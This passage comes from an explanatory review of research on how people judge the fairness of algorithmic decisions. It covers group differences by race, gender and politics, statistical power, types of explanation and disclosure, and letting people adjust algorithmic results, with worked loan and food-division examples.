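| Average rating (1 to 7) | White participant loses | White participant's friend loses | Participant of colour loses | Friend of participant of colour loses |
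|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the result | 3.14 | 3.09 | 2.83 | 3.31 |
| Trust in the system | 2.84 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 2.89 |
| Tendency to question the result | 4.69 | 5.37 | 5.36 | 4.89 |
| Negative emotion | 4.53 | 4.76 | 4.98 | 4.19 |
| Likelihood in everyday life | 3.50 | 4.32 | 4.07 | 3.96 |

Participants of colour rated the result 0.48 points less fair when they lost than when their friend did (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.81). That is 8% of the scale's range, or a little under half a standard deviation. White participants' fairness ratings differed by 0.05 points between the two cases, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.65), so the "opposite patterns" that the abstract reports for them do not extend to fairness. They do hold for trust, which was 0.28 points higher when White participants lost themselves, and for their tendency to question the result, which was 0.68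 points lower.

Averaged over both versions, White participants rated fairness at about 3.12 and participants of colour at about 3.07. From these averages alone, a researcher would have concluded that race was irrelevant. Because nearly three-quarters of the sample was White, an analysis that ignored race would have found that personally losing lowered fairness ratings by only about 0.1 points.

The type of loss mattered too. Participants gave the lowest fairness ratings to higher insurance premiums, recommendations of lower-paid jobs and higher interest rates. Kim and colleagues conclude that explicit economic losses make a result seem less fair. Yet one of the three highest-rated scenarios was a job interview in which the two friends did equally well and only one got an offer, which is surely an economic loss for the other. Perhaps participants accepted that only one friend could get the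 job, whereas an insurer could easily charge both the same.

### Is past discrimination the reason?

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to experience. In their account, people who have often faced discrimination recognise it sooner, so a Black applicant sees a refusal as something that has happened to her before, while a White applicant takes it for a glitch. The scenarios allowed such inferences because they described who lost without stating that race was the cause.

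Kim and colleagues didn't ask participants about past discrimination, so they couldn't check whether those who had experienced more of it reacted more strongly. The nearest measure is how likely participants thought each result was in everyday life. The researchers write that participants of colour considered discrimination against themselves more likely than discrimination against others, but the difference was only 0.11 points (p = 0.57), and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. White participants thought themselves clearly less likely to lose out than their friends of colour, by 0.82 points.

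The same figures also fit the explanation that the loser's race matters more than the rater's experience. When a person of colour lost, trust averaged 2.57 among White participants and 2.49 among participants of colour, and their tendency to question the result was almost identical, at 5.37 and 5.36. When the White participant or the friend of a participant of colour lost, both groups trusted the system more and questioned it less. Both groups may have heard that algorithms discriminate against people of colour, which people can learn without experiencing it themselves.

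Fairness ratings fit this explanation less well, since White participants gave similar ratings no matter who lost. This may be because the question asked about the result "for you". A White participant could think the bank had wronged her friend and still see nothing unfair in the result for herself.

Of the 162 participants of colour, 68 had chosen a friend who was also a person of colour, such as a Black participant with an Asian friend. Their ratings provide a partial test, because if only the loser's status as a person of colour mattered, they should have reacted the same way whichever of the two lost. They also rated fairness and trust lower when they were the ones who lost, though participants with White friends seemed to react more strongly. This suggests that both the personal loss and the loser's race matter, but the evidence is weak because the group is so small.

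Qualitative research also suggests that experience matters, but doesn't isolate its effect. In a 2018 study described by Starke and colleagues, people from traditionally marginalised groups connected unfair algorithms with national debates about ethnic and economic inequality, and said such unfairness could substantially affect their trust in a company. A stronger test would measure participants' past experience of discrimination before the experiment, then check whether it predicts reactions among people of the same race.

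### Groups with no history

Researchers can also test the role of history by using groups that have none. Gemalmaz and Yin (2022), in *Understanding Decision Subjects’ Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, randomly assigned 809 American crowd workers to a "red" or "blue" group in a game about small business loans. Players could apply to a bank's AI system up to ten times. An application cost 50 coins and an approval paid 100, and players exchanged their remaining coins for real money at the end. After each round, they saw their own decision and a summary of the decisions on about a thousand simulated applicants from the two colour groups combined.

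| Chance of approval | High credit score | Low credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Fair system, both groups | 70% | 30% |
| Unfair system, red group | 90% | 40% |
| Unfair system, blue group | 50% | 20% |

Players rated the fair and unfair systems about equally on average, on a scale from 6 to 30. But the blue players rated the unfair system 0.68 points lower than players rated the fair one (p = 0.04), a difference of less than 3% of the scale's range. They also stopped applying about 0.7 rounds sooner. The red players, whom the unfair system favoured, rated it 0.57 points higher, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

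A player's creditworthiness made more difference. Players in the lowest of the 12 credit ranges rated the unfair system an estimated 0.86 points higher than the fair one. This difference fell by 0.18 points with each higher range, so players in the highest range rated the unfair system an estimated 1.12 points lower than the fair one. Gemalmaz and Yin attribute the higher ratings mainly to red players with poor credit, who were getting loans that a fair system would have refused them more often.

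The blue players also got fewer loans themselves, so their lower ratings could reflect either their group's disadvantage or their own losses. In a second experiment, with 636 people, Gemalmaz and Yin made every player red and kept the players' chances of approval at 70% or 30%. They varied only how the system treated the simulated blue applicants. Players rated the system as fairest when it approved blue applicants more often than red ones, and this rating was reliably higher than the one for the version that treated both groups equally (p = 0.01).

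This result is strange if people mainly dislike seeing their group fall behind. One explanation, suggested by some players' comments, is that they had noticed how many people got loans. An exploratory analysis of both experiments supports this. Fairness ratings were about one point higher with ten more approvals per hundred applicants, while the estimated effect of belonging to the disfavoured group was −0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Whether players kept applying depended almost entirely on their own chances of approval.

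Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that real social groups might have produced a stronger reaction, because race and gender have histories that the red and blue groups lack. That would fit Kim's experiment with friends, but the two studies can't be compared directly because Kim's participants lost in every scenario or watched a friend lose, while the loan players won some rounds and lost others. Running the same game with racial groups and with colour groups would show how much that history affects the reaction.

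### The officials whom a machine would replace

A person's group can also affect what they expect from the human alternative. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, tested this with a mock news story about a local government considering either police officers or a red-light camera for a dangerous junction. Some respondents saw the story with a photograph of two Black officers, and others with a photograph of two White officers.

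Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, a summary of the experiment, reports that among the 116 Black respondents, 69% of those who saw White officers rated the camera as fairer than the police, compared with 45% of those who saw Black officers. Those who saw White officers were also more likely to prefer the camera (59% compared with 43%). The officers' race made no significant difference among the 278 White respondents.

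If about half of the Black respondents saw each photograph, the 95% confidence interval for the 24-point difference in fairness runs from roughly 6 to 42 points, so the effect could be small or very large. The reason for it is clearer. A camera can issue a fine but can't search a car, and 36% of the Black respondents who saw White officers put the likelihood of a search among the two factors that mattered most for fairness in policing, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers.

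An experiment on welfare suggests that this advantage depends on the setting. In *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022) had people choose welfare application reviewers from among AI systems and officials of varying race and gender. Respondents of all races generally preferred a Black woman with five to six years of training. When no Black official was available, Black respondents had no clear preference between the AI and the other officials. The researchers deliberately chose a task with lower stakes than policing, and a welfare reviewer who never meets the applicant poses no threat of a search. Respondents also expected the AI to be more efficient than officials but less able to apply equity.

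Opinions about police treatment can affect support for traffic cameras among the wider public too. Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases if Used as a Tool to Limit Interactions With Police* reports a survey of 1,468 US adults. Of those who disapproved of racial profiling, 83% supported cameras, compared with 61% of those who strongly approved of it, who made up 8% of respondents. Support can also depend on road safety or dislike of fines, so the survey is only indirect evidence of which option people consider fair.

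People who expect human prejudice do not always welcome a machine. In an older survey reported by the news organisation Capital B, Pew asked people who see racial bias in hiring as a problem whether AI would help. Among Black respondents, 47% thought it would improve matters, compared with 54% of White and Hispanic respondents and 64% of Asian Americans. Black respondents were also the most likely to think AI would make the bias worse (20%). These results may differ from those of the camera experiment partly because a red-light camera applies one visible rule to every car, while a hiring system may have learned from the decisions of the recruiters whom applicants distrust.

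### Gender and political views

As with race, a person's gender seems to matter most when the question is about gender. In two studies that Starke and colleagues review, from 2017 and 2020, women objected more strongly than men to an algorithm that used gender as an input. But men and women did not differ reliably in another survey from 2020, which asked in general terms whether a human or an AI would make the fairer decision. Overall, 54% chose the AI and 33% the human.

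In studies from 2018 and 2020, Nina Grgić-Hlača and her colleagues found that American conservatives rated using sensitive information, such as race and gender, as an input fairer than liberals did. Liberals' fairness ratings also fell substantially more than conservatives' when an input widened the disparity between groups.

This finding complicates the conclusion from the COMPAS survey that people mostly disagree about facts. A liberal and a conservative could agree that using a defendant's neighbourhood would widen the racial gap in bail decisions but disagree about how much that matters, and better data would not settle that disagreement. Both findings can still be true, because relevance dominated most judgements in that survey and most of its inputs were less politically charged than race.

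Newer evidence on chatbots concerns trust and belief rather than fairness. Petzel and Sowerby (2025), in *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions*, report three preregistered experiments in which people saw exchanges with ChatGPT, some of which contained racial or gender disparities in salary. Black Americans and women found language models more trustworthy after unbiased exchanges than after prejudiced ones. Higher trustworthiness accounted for a stronger intention to use the models only in these groups.

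White Americans were more likely to intend to use language models when the prejudiced answers matched their own implicit racial biases, meaning associations that people hold without necessarily endorsing them. Men reacted similarly to answers that matched their implicit gender biases. An average over all White participants or all men would hide these differences. Fairness ratings may not follow the same pattern, though, since White participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues changed their trust in a system but not their view of its fairness.

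Gender and politics can also interact. Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered experiments with 2,065 US adults, in which a chatbot's answer included an unsupported sexist stereotype. Conservative women thought the stereotype was more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features. Neither liberal women nor conservative men showed this effect. Someone who believes a stereotype presumably has less reason to call the answer biased, so women as a group may not be more alert than men to sexism in a machine.

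### Education and knowledge of AI

Education had different effects in different studies. In the 2020 survey that found no difference between men and women, education and age affected how fair people considered AI and the reasons they gave. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, education mainly affected how much people's own results influenced their judgement.

Studies disagree on whether people with more technical knowledge consider algorithms fairer. In a 2017 laboratory study that Starke and colleagues review, groups used an algorithm to divide things such as rent and household chores, and people who knew more about programming considered it less fair. In the 2020 national survey experiment on media, health and justice, people with more knowledge considered automated decisions fairer. The two studies measured different things. Someone who can program may see what a formula for dividing chores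 leaves out, while someone who has only read about AI may have lost some vague fears about it. Both results are correlations, so people who already liked algorithms may also have learned more about them.

The national survey also found that people who felt able to protect their data online tended to see automated decisions as fairer, and that people who worried about how organisations use personal data saw them as less fair. Researchers who don't measure these attitudes separately could easily mistake such differences for effects of technical knowledge.

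In a 2019 study, people who understood the mathematical definition of a fairness criterion were more likely to reject it. Training in AI might therefore not make a company's critics more agreeable, particularly if they object to the criterion itself.

### Beyond Europe and North America

Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States and Europe, and so do its categories. The category "people of colour" groups together participants with very different histories in the United States, and would be of little use in a country where caste, religion or language determines who faces discrimination.

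Research in India suggests that the complaints may also differ. Starke and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues in which missing data and the misrepresentation of subgroups were critical reasons for seeing algorithms as unfair. American surveys often ask whether a system should use a fact it already has about someone, such as her race or her friends' arrests, but a system can also lack the facts it needs. If a lender judges applicants by their banking records, a woman who has always been paid in cash may have few records to show, and a rule against using her sex or religion will not fix that.

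Sambasivan's study can't show how common such concerns are or how they compare with those of Americans. To compare countries, researchers would need to check that people in each country understand the questions the same way, then give them the same cases.

### Why small groups make null results hard to read

A study may find that race or gender made no difference because one of the groups had too few people. Suppose n people rate a system, half of them see each of two versions, and the ratings have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the difference between the two average ratings is 2σ/√n. To have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual threshold, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.6σ/√n.

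Applied to the experiment with friends, where fairness ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, the formula gives these figures.

| Group | People | Smallest difference the study would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 604 | 0.25 points |
| White participants | 442 | 0.29 points |
| Participants of colour | 162 | 0.48 points |
| One-third of the participants of colour | 54 | 0.84 points |

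Kim and colleagues found an effect of 0.48 points among participants of colour, which was right at the limit of what they could expect to detect. If the true effect had been half as large, they would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding it, and readers might have taken missing it as evidence that being the target makes no difference. Separate results for Black, Asian and Native American participants would have been even less reliable.

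Showing that two groups react differently is harder than showing that one group reacts, because the difference combines the errors in both estimates. This experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the reactions of White participants and participants of colour if that difference was about 0.56 points. Recruiting equal numbers from the two groups would have lowered that threshold only to about 0.50. Detecting a difference of 0.25 points with the same mix of people would have required about 3,000 participants.

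Testing many traits creates the opposite problem. If a researcher tests ten independent traits that have no effect, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will appear statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. Some of the conflicting findings on age, education and technical knowledge may have arisen this way, particularly where researchers tested the traits without predicting which would matter.

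## Explanations and other disclosures

A bank decides what to tell applicants about its system, though it can't influence their politics or past experience of discrimination. It can explain a single decision to the applicant concerned, for example by writing to the refused woman that her missed payments counted against her. It can also give everyone the same information about the whole system, such as how it works, how often it makes mistakes about men and about women, who audited it, or what data the developers trained it on.

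A woman refused by a bank might know exactly why it refused her but not that it wrongly refuses more women than men. Or she might read a complete audit and still not know what to change before she applies again. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) proposes that organisations also justify their developers' choices, such as why they picked one source of data or preferred an accurate model that is hard to interpret. The paper does not test this proposal, and it notes that earlier research had dealt only with explanations of outcomes.

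### One refusal explained in four ways

Suppose the bank's system gives each applicant a score:

score = (income − 20) + years in current job − debts − 5 × missed payments

Income and debts are in thousands of pounds, and the bank lends to anyone who scores zero or more. The woman earns £28,000, has been in her job for six years, owes £9,000 and missed three payments while she was in hospital. Her score is 8 + 6 − 9 − 15 = −10.

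Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, sorted the explanations that computer scientists and lawyers had proposed into four types. The examples below use each type to explain the woman's refusal.

| Type | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Input influence (the weight of each input) | These facts affected your score: income +8, time in your job +6, existing debts −9, missed payments −15. |
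| Sensitivity (what would have changed the result) | We would have approved your loan if you had missed one payment instead of three, or if you earned £38,000. |
| Case-based (the most similar past case) | A previous customer earned £27,000, had been in her job for five years, owed £10,000 and had missed three payments. She did not repay her loan. |
| Demographic (figures for people like the applicant) | We approve 44% of applicants in their thirties, 38% of those who earn between £25,000 and £30,000, and 31% of women. |

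The first two letters follow from the formula. The woman is ten points short, her last two missed payments took away ten, and another £10,000 of income would add ten. Most machine-learning models can't be written as one line of arithmetic, so a program has to estimate such figures, for instance by altering an application slightly and checking how the result changes. The similar customer comes from the training data, the past examples from which the system learned. The approval rates come from counting past decisions and would be the same for any woman of her age and income, however many payments she had missed.

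### Seeing one type or several

Binns and colleagues wrote short cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts, each ending badly for the person concerned. They interviewed 19 people in a British city, then ran two online experiments. They left the flight cases out of the experiments because nearly all the interviewees had judged them very unfair.

In the larger experiment, 325 people each rated 12 cases on a 5-point scale. Each participant saw one type of explanation throughout, or none. The type made little difference to their ratings, except on whether the process was fair in the loan cases (p = 0.046) and whether the system had considered appropriate factors (p = 0.001). The researchers ran enough tests across settings and questions that the first result could easily be due to chance.

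In the other experiment, 65 people each read about someone rejected by four lenders or four insurers, each of which gave a different type of explanation. This time, the type of explanation affected ratings of the process and of the factors in both settings. In the loan cases, it also affected whether participants thought the person deserved the result. Case-based explanations did worst, most consistently when compared with sensitivity explanations. These effects were small to medium (partial eta squared between 0.04 and 0.08, calculated from the reported test statistics).

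Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing the same type of explanation get used to it and pay more attention to the case itself. An applicant who deals with one bank is in that position, while someone who applies to four lenders in a week can compare their letters. Neither experiment shows whether an explanation is better than no explanation. The second experiment had no condition without an explanation, and the reported tests from the first appear to compare the four types only with each other.

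The interviews suggest why explaining a decision by citing a similar past case can seem unfair. One participant objected that nobody knew why the earlier borrower had failed to repay, since he might have fallen terminally ill. Another said that a candidate who resembled someone with a poor record might still do well. Participants complained that demographic figures gave the person nothing to act on, and one said that a percentage took no account of a man's actual ability. People shown a list of weights could dispute the weights themselves. One participant agreed that existing debts were relevant to a loan but thought the system had given them too much weight.

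Participants were more willing to accept a refusal when the explanation included a realistic alternative, such as borrowing less. The sensitivity letter in the table doesn't offer one. The woman can't go back and make the payments she missed in hospital, and she can't easily raise her income to £38,000. A better letter would offer her a smaller loan, if the bank's formula took the size of the loan into account.

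Jonathan Dodge and colleagues compared the same four types in 2019, using program-generated explanations. *Who Made That Decision and Why?* (Shulner-Tal and colleagues, 2024) reports that this study also found that people typically viewed case-based explanations as less fair. The more than 160 participants were more confident that they understood the model, and rated it as fairer, when explanations gave input weights or demographic figures. Case-based and sensitivity explanations better exposed inconsistencies between individual cases. An explanation can therefore get low ratings because it has shown people a real fault.

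### Certificates and the pull of the result

In 2022, Shulner-Tal and two colleagues at the University of Haifa added a fifth type, a certificate, to the comparison. Their participants judged software that recommended for or against hiring an average graduate. Some read that authorised experts and regulators had tested the system for discrimination and found that it met the requirements. The certificate contains nothing about the candidate, so it is a disclosure about the whole system.

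Perceived fairness depended mainly on whether the recommendation was positive or negative. Explanations affected fairness ratings when it was positive. When it was negative, they helped people understand the result but had a negligible effect on the ratings. This suggests that explaining a refusal may do little to placate applicants, even though people mostly ask for explanations after bad news.

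The 2024 experiment varied whether an AI or a human made the recommendation, and participants considered the AI less fair and harder to understand than the human. Shulner-Tal and colleagues report that case-based, sensitivity and certification explanations narrowed this gap and may have closed it.

The good result for case-based explanations seems to conflict with the earlier research, but differences in wording may explain this. In one of the cases that Binns and colleagues used, an insurer justified a driver's higher premium by describing a similar customer who later had an accident, so a stranger's accident counted against her. In the 2022 Haifa text, the similar candidate had only received the same recommendation, which is evidence of consistency, a quality people value in a procedure. If the 2024 experiment used wording similar to the Haifa text, the two groups of researchers were testing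 different information, though both called it a case-based explanation.

The same problem affects the other types. According to the demographic text in the 2022 experiment, the software recommended only 17% of candidates from the top tenth of their class and gave a negative recommendation to 36% of those with ten years' relevant experience. A reader could easily conclude that the software was bad at its job, and researchers could learn little from that reaction about demographic explanations in general. To compare types rather than texts, researchers would have to write several versions of each type and check that the ranking stayed the same.

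### How much to tell people

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, gave some participants the same explanations of a system as others plus additional ones. People who got more information rated the system's informational fairness higher. Those who gave higher ratings also tended to find the system more trustworthy, though this second link is a correlation.

Participants' comments showed that they wanted explanations to agree with each other and with what they already expected, and that they wanted advice they could act on. They also wanted to know whether increasing a factor always moves the score in the same direction. In the formula above, more debt always lowers the score. A more complicated model might give lower scores both to people with large debts and to people who have never borrowed. With such a model, the woman could not tell from "existing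 debts −9" whether to pay off everything or keep a small loan.

Reasons also seem to increase perceived fairness more when they are about the individual. In a 2024 experiment with 4,250 participants, researchers varied the reasons given for decisions in three public-sector scenarios. Giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, and sufficiently individualised reasons largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between the two. This fits Newman and colleagues' finding that people expect an algorithm to ignore their circumstances, because a detailed reason is some evidence that the algorithm considered those circumstances.

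More information did not help in the resource-allocation experiments by Esch and colleagues or in the Mechanical Turk experiment. Participants in those experiments rated how fair the process was, whereas Schoeffer's rated how well someone had explained it. This difference probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

Shulner-Tal and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which describing a system's inputs in words made it seem fairer, while scatterplots made it seem less fair. They also cite a 2023 loan experiment in which explanations raised perceived informational fairness more among people who knew little about AI. The explanations' average effect was large (partial eta squared = 0.22).

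### Better informed, but not more fairly treated

Informational fairness is the easiest of the four kinds to change because the questionnaires partly measure whether people received an explanation. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), participants rated whether the system explained its procedures thoroughly, whether they understood the process, and whether they had enough information to judge if the procedures were "fair or unfair". Someone who had just learned that a bank deducts points for being a woman could strongly agree with all three.

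Understanding a process is only loosely related to approving of it. In the larger experiment by Binns and colleagues, participants' ratings of how well they understood the process correlated at 0.40 with how fair they considered it and at 0.36 with whether they thought the person deserved the result. The fairness and deservedness ratings correlated with each other at 0.69.

Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, measured all four kinds of fairness in one experiment. They invited 801 people in Britain to apply to join a fictitious pool of well-paid survey participants. Some applicants read that an algorithm would review their demographic details and mindset and compare them with data on earlier successful applicants. Others read only that an algorithm would decide. The researchers then accepted or rejected applicants at random. These averages, on a scale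 from 1 to 7, are calculated from the regression coefficients.

| Kind of fairness | Rejected, no description | Rejected, description | Accepted, no description | Accepted, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 3.61 | 4.09 | 4.58 | 5.11 |
| Procedural | 3.36 | 3.57 | 4.73 | 4.71 |
| Distributive | 2.54 | 2.58 | 5.63 | 5.49 |
| Interpersonal | 4.55 | 4.79 | 5.83 | 5.79 |

The description raised ratings of informational fairness by about half a point, or 8% of the scale's range, among both rejected and accepted applicants. It had no reliable effect on ratings of the other three kinds of fairness. Acceptance raised every rating, and it raised distributive fairness by about three points, or half the range. Accepted applicants who had read no description even rated the information higher than rejected applicants who had read one.

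The result for procedural fairness is inconclusive. Among rejected applicants, the estimated effect was 0.21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.48. The description may have had no effect, or it may have made the process seem moderately fairer, by as much as the 0.48 points estimated for informational fairness. For distributive fairness, the interval runs from −0.27 to 0.35, which rules out an effect close to that of being accepted.

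The description may also have put people off by disclosing that the algorithm used demographic details, which many people object to. Applicants may well have felt better informed without liking the process any more. Ochmann and colleagues instead suggest that applicants might have needed a more detailed account of the procedure and its rules. An experiment could test both ideas by varying whether the description mentions demographic inputs and how much detail it gives.

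Another version of the algorithm had a name, Emily, with a woman's photograph, a friendly greeting, emojis and deliberate typing errors, but no description of how the algorithm worked. Among rejected applicants, it still raised perceived informational fairness by 0.36 points, about three-quarters of the effect of describing the algorithm, and perceived interpersonal fairness by 0.84 points. There was weaker evidence that it made the procedure seem less fair (by 0.25 points, p < 0.1). A company that measures its openness by asking applicants whether they feel well informed might therefore get a better score without disclosing anything more.

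### Training data, labellers and bias warnings

Most research has focused on explanations of single decisions, but a few experiments tested disclosures about the quality of a whole system. In a 2022 experiment on AI-assisted decisions, researchers told participants how fair the AI was. Participants' ratings fell when the stated fairness was low and rose when it was high. They seem to have largely believed these statements, as people on Mechanical Turk did with the table of error rates.

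A developer can also disclose where the training data came from and who labelled it, meaning who marked each example with the right answer, such as "happy" or "sad" for a photograph of a face. *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Chen and Sundar varied the apparent quality of the labelling and whether the system's performance was biased. Signs of careful labelling made the training data seem more credible, which in turn increased trust, but not when the system showed racial bias. People apparently stopped relying on these signs once they could see the results for themselves. Chen and Sundar measured trust, so this doesn't show whether careful labelling makes a system seem fairer.

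The experiment by Guo and colleagues also measured trust rather than perceived fairness, along with people's intention to use generative AI. In August 2024, 437 US adults read a short essay about either gender bias in generative AI or the technology's general development. They then chose two occupations from a list of six, including surgeon, engineer and lawyer, and used a mock application to produce four pictures of each. Half of the participants got only pictures of men, and the other half got two men and two women for each occupation.

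On average, neither the warning nor the all-male pictures had a reliable effect on trust. The researchers then took into account how strongly participants said the people around them approved of generative AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. This table shows how much the all-male pictures changed trust, also measured from 1 to 5.

| Approval of AI among people around the participant | No warning | Warning |
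|---|---|---|
| Lowest (1) | +0.36 | −0.49 |
| Middle (3) | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Highest (5) | −0.45 | +0.33 |

Only the −0.45 estimate is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Among people whose friends and colleagues strongly approved of AI, seeing the bias lowered trust in those who had not been warned about it, but made no significant difference in those who had. Guo and colleagues suggest that the warned participants got conflicting messages from a critical essay and an enthusiastic social circle, and so gave less weight to their own experience. A simpler possibility is that they already expected the bias, so seeing it did not lower their trust. But that would not easily explain why the warning seemed to have the opposite effect among people whose social circles disapproved of AI.

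This pattern needs to be replicated before anyone acts on it. The pictures had almost no effect on the typical participant, who was near the middle of the approval scale, and the estimates for the two ends depend on straight lines fitted to everyone's answers. Adding the three-way combination raised the variance the model explained only from 11% to 12%. All participants had also answered questions about AI bias beforehand, which may have mildly warned them about it.

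Guo and colleagues recommend disclaimers that acknowledge bias upfront. But if a warning protects trust, that mainly benefits the company selling the product. Someone who asks for pictures of four engineers and gets four men has a good reason to trust the tool less. Because the trust questions covered matters such as reliability and risk, a participant could also have found the pictures unfair to women and still trusted the tool to draft an email.

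### Why disclosure can help or hurt

Lindermayr and colleagues expect people to judge a system as they understand it. If so, a disclosure changes the judgement only when it changes that understanding, and the direction depends on what the person believed before. The refused woman might suspect that the bank marked her down for her sex or surname. A list of weights would answer that suspicion if she believed the list. But if she had assumed that the bank would make allowances for illness, the same list would show her that it took off 15 points regardless.

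This can make a disclosure appear to have no effect even when it changes people's ratings. Suppose the bank refuses 100 people. Half suspect that it considered their sex and rate the process 3 out of 7, while the other half assume that it considered their circumstances and rate it 5. The bank then sends everyone the list, which shows that it did neither, and they all settle on 4. The average is 4 both before and after, although every applicant's rating has changed. Opposing shifts like these may explain some of the null results above, but it is hard to tell because few of the studies asked people in advance how they thought the system worked.

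Disclosing a disparity has more predictable effects. People who learn that a system treats groups or individuals unequally usually rate it as less fair. In a 2019 study on dividing goods, explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a division was uneven, and raised it when they showed that everyone had benefited equally. On Mechanical Turk, publishing details about the algorithm made the effect of a visible bias somewhat worse. Perhaps once people had the details, they could no longer assume that the unequal error rates had a good reason they hadn't heard.

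Giving the reason for a design choice may help, as the argument for using race did in the bail survey by Nyarko and colleagues. A list of inputs would have shown respondents only that the tool used race. The justifications that Yurrita and colleagues want organisations to publish might help in the same way, at least when they are good. If an organisation chose a biased data source because it was the cheapest, publishing that reason will presumably make the system seem less fair.

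A certificate is different because it can address a suspicion without disclosing a rule or disparity that someone might reject, which may be why it did well in the Haifa experiment. But people have to trust whoever issued it. The Haifa text attributed the certification to experts and regulators, whereas the University of Kansas research suggests that applicants won't believe an employer who vouches for its own AI. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but an experiment could give everyone the same certificate and vary only whether it was signed by the bank itself, a paid auditor, a regulator or a consumer group.

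## Letting people adjust the result

Besides explaining its refusal, the bank could give the woman some control over the decision. In their courtroom research in the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker proposed that people find a decision fairer when they have more control over it. Process control is the power to influence the information or rules a decision is based on. The woman would have some process control if she could tell the bank about her hospital stay before it scored her. Outcome control is the power to change or reject a result after the system has produced it, for instance by appealing the refusal or taking a smaller loan instead.

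*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons, drawn from this older research, why control might matter. The practical reason is that people can use control to get a better result or correct a mistake. The social reason is that giving people a say shows that the decision-maker respects them. If only the practical reason counted, control that changed nothing would not make a decision seem fairer, whereas if control is mainly a sign of respect, the offer alone should help.

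### Dividing food by algorithm

Lee and colleagues tested outcome control in a laboratory with 71 people, in 23 groups of two to seven. Each group had to divide snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, and participants kept what they got. Without talking to each other, they used Spliddit, a free website that divides things by algorithm, to enter how much they wanted each item. They then saw who would get what, and rated the fairness of their own share and of the group's overall result from 1 to 7.

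Next, the researchers explained the algorithm step by step and showed a table of everyone's preferences and the points each person had received. Participants rated the same division again. Each participant could then rearrange the items on a screen that recalculated everyone's points. The group discussed whether to change the division, and participants gave a third rating.

For each possible division, the algorithm multiplies the participants' points together, and it picks the division with the largest product. Suppose two people, A and B, each spread 100 points over three items.

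| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's points | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| B's points | 60 | 10 | 30 |

A gets items 2 and 3, worth 50 points to her, and B gets item 1, worth 60 points to him. The product is 50 × 60 = 3,000, and the next best division (item 2 for A, the rest for B) gives 30 × 90 = 2,700. B might have felt cheated when he saw that A got two items and he got one, but the table of points shows him that the shares are nearly equal in value and that his is worth slightly more.

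Now suppose A likes all three items about equally and enters 34, 33 and 33, while B puts all 100 points on item 1. The algorithm hands out the items as before, because the product of their points, 66 × 100 = 6,600, is higher than under any other split. But A gets 66 points and B gets 100. Even if A was happy with her two items, seeing the same display could give her a reason to complain.

Participants had mixed reactions. One woman received so many items that she wondered whether the other person had given them to her because she was a woman, until she saw that he had only wanted particular ones. Others who got their first choice assumed that everyone else had too, and thought the division less fair when they saw the points. A few disagreed with the rule itself, including one who would have preferred more equal totals even if they were lower. Some participants blamed themselves for a bad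 result, rather than the algorithm, because they thought they had entered their preferences badly.

Lee and colleagues report the ratings separately for people who first gave a 6 or 7 and people who first gave a 5 or less. The rows for everyone combine the two groups, weighted by group size.

| What participants rated | First rating | After the explanation | After adjustment and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
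| Own share, first rated 6–7 (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, first rated 1–5 (27 people) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Own share, everyone | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Group's result, first rated 6–7 (28 people) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's result, first rated 1–5 (43 people) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |
| Group's result, everyone | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

The explanation seems to have lowered high ratings and raised low ones, but some of this would probably have happened without it. Someone who ticks 7 can't go any higher, and may have been in a generous mood. Extreme first ratings tend to be followed by ones closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. It doesn't distort the averages across all participants, which moved by only about 0.2 points after the explanation, down for participants' own shares and up for the group's result. After the adjustment phase, they rose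 by 0.8 and 0.9 points, or about 14% of the scale's range.

Yet only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed the division, so most participants were rating the same food for the third time.

The interviews suggest two explanations. Some participants had looked for a better division, failed to find one and concluded that the algorithm's was the best available. For them, control seems to have worked as a kind of explanation of the result. In the second example above, A can only get more than 66 points by taking item 1, which would leave B with nothing he wants. Trying this on the screen might well convince her more than reading about it.

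Other participants valued the conversation. One learned that somebody wanted an item for her flight, and thought that person should definitely have it. Another didn't get the item she wanted most, but thought it was kind of a group member to offer her two others, even though she didn't want those either. This fits the social reason for valuing control, although the respect came from the other people in the room, not from the algorithm or whoever had chosen it.

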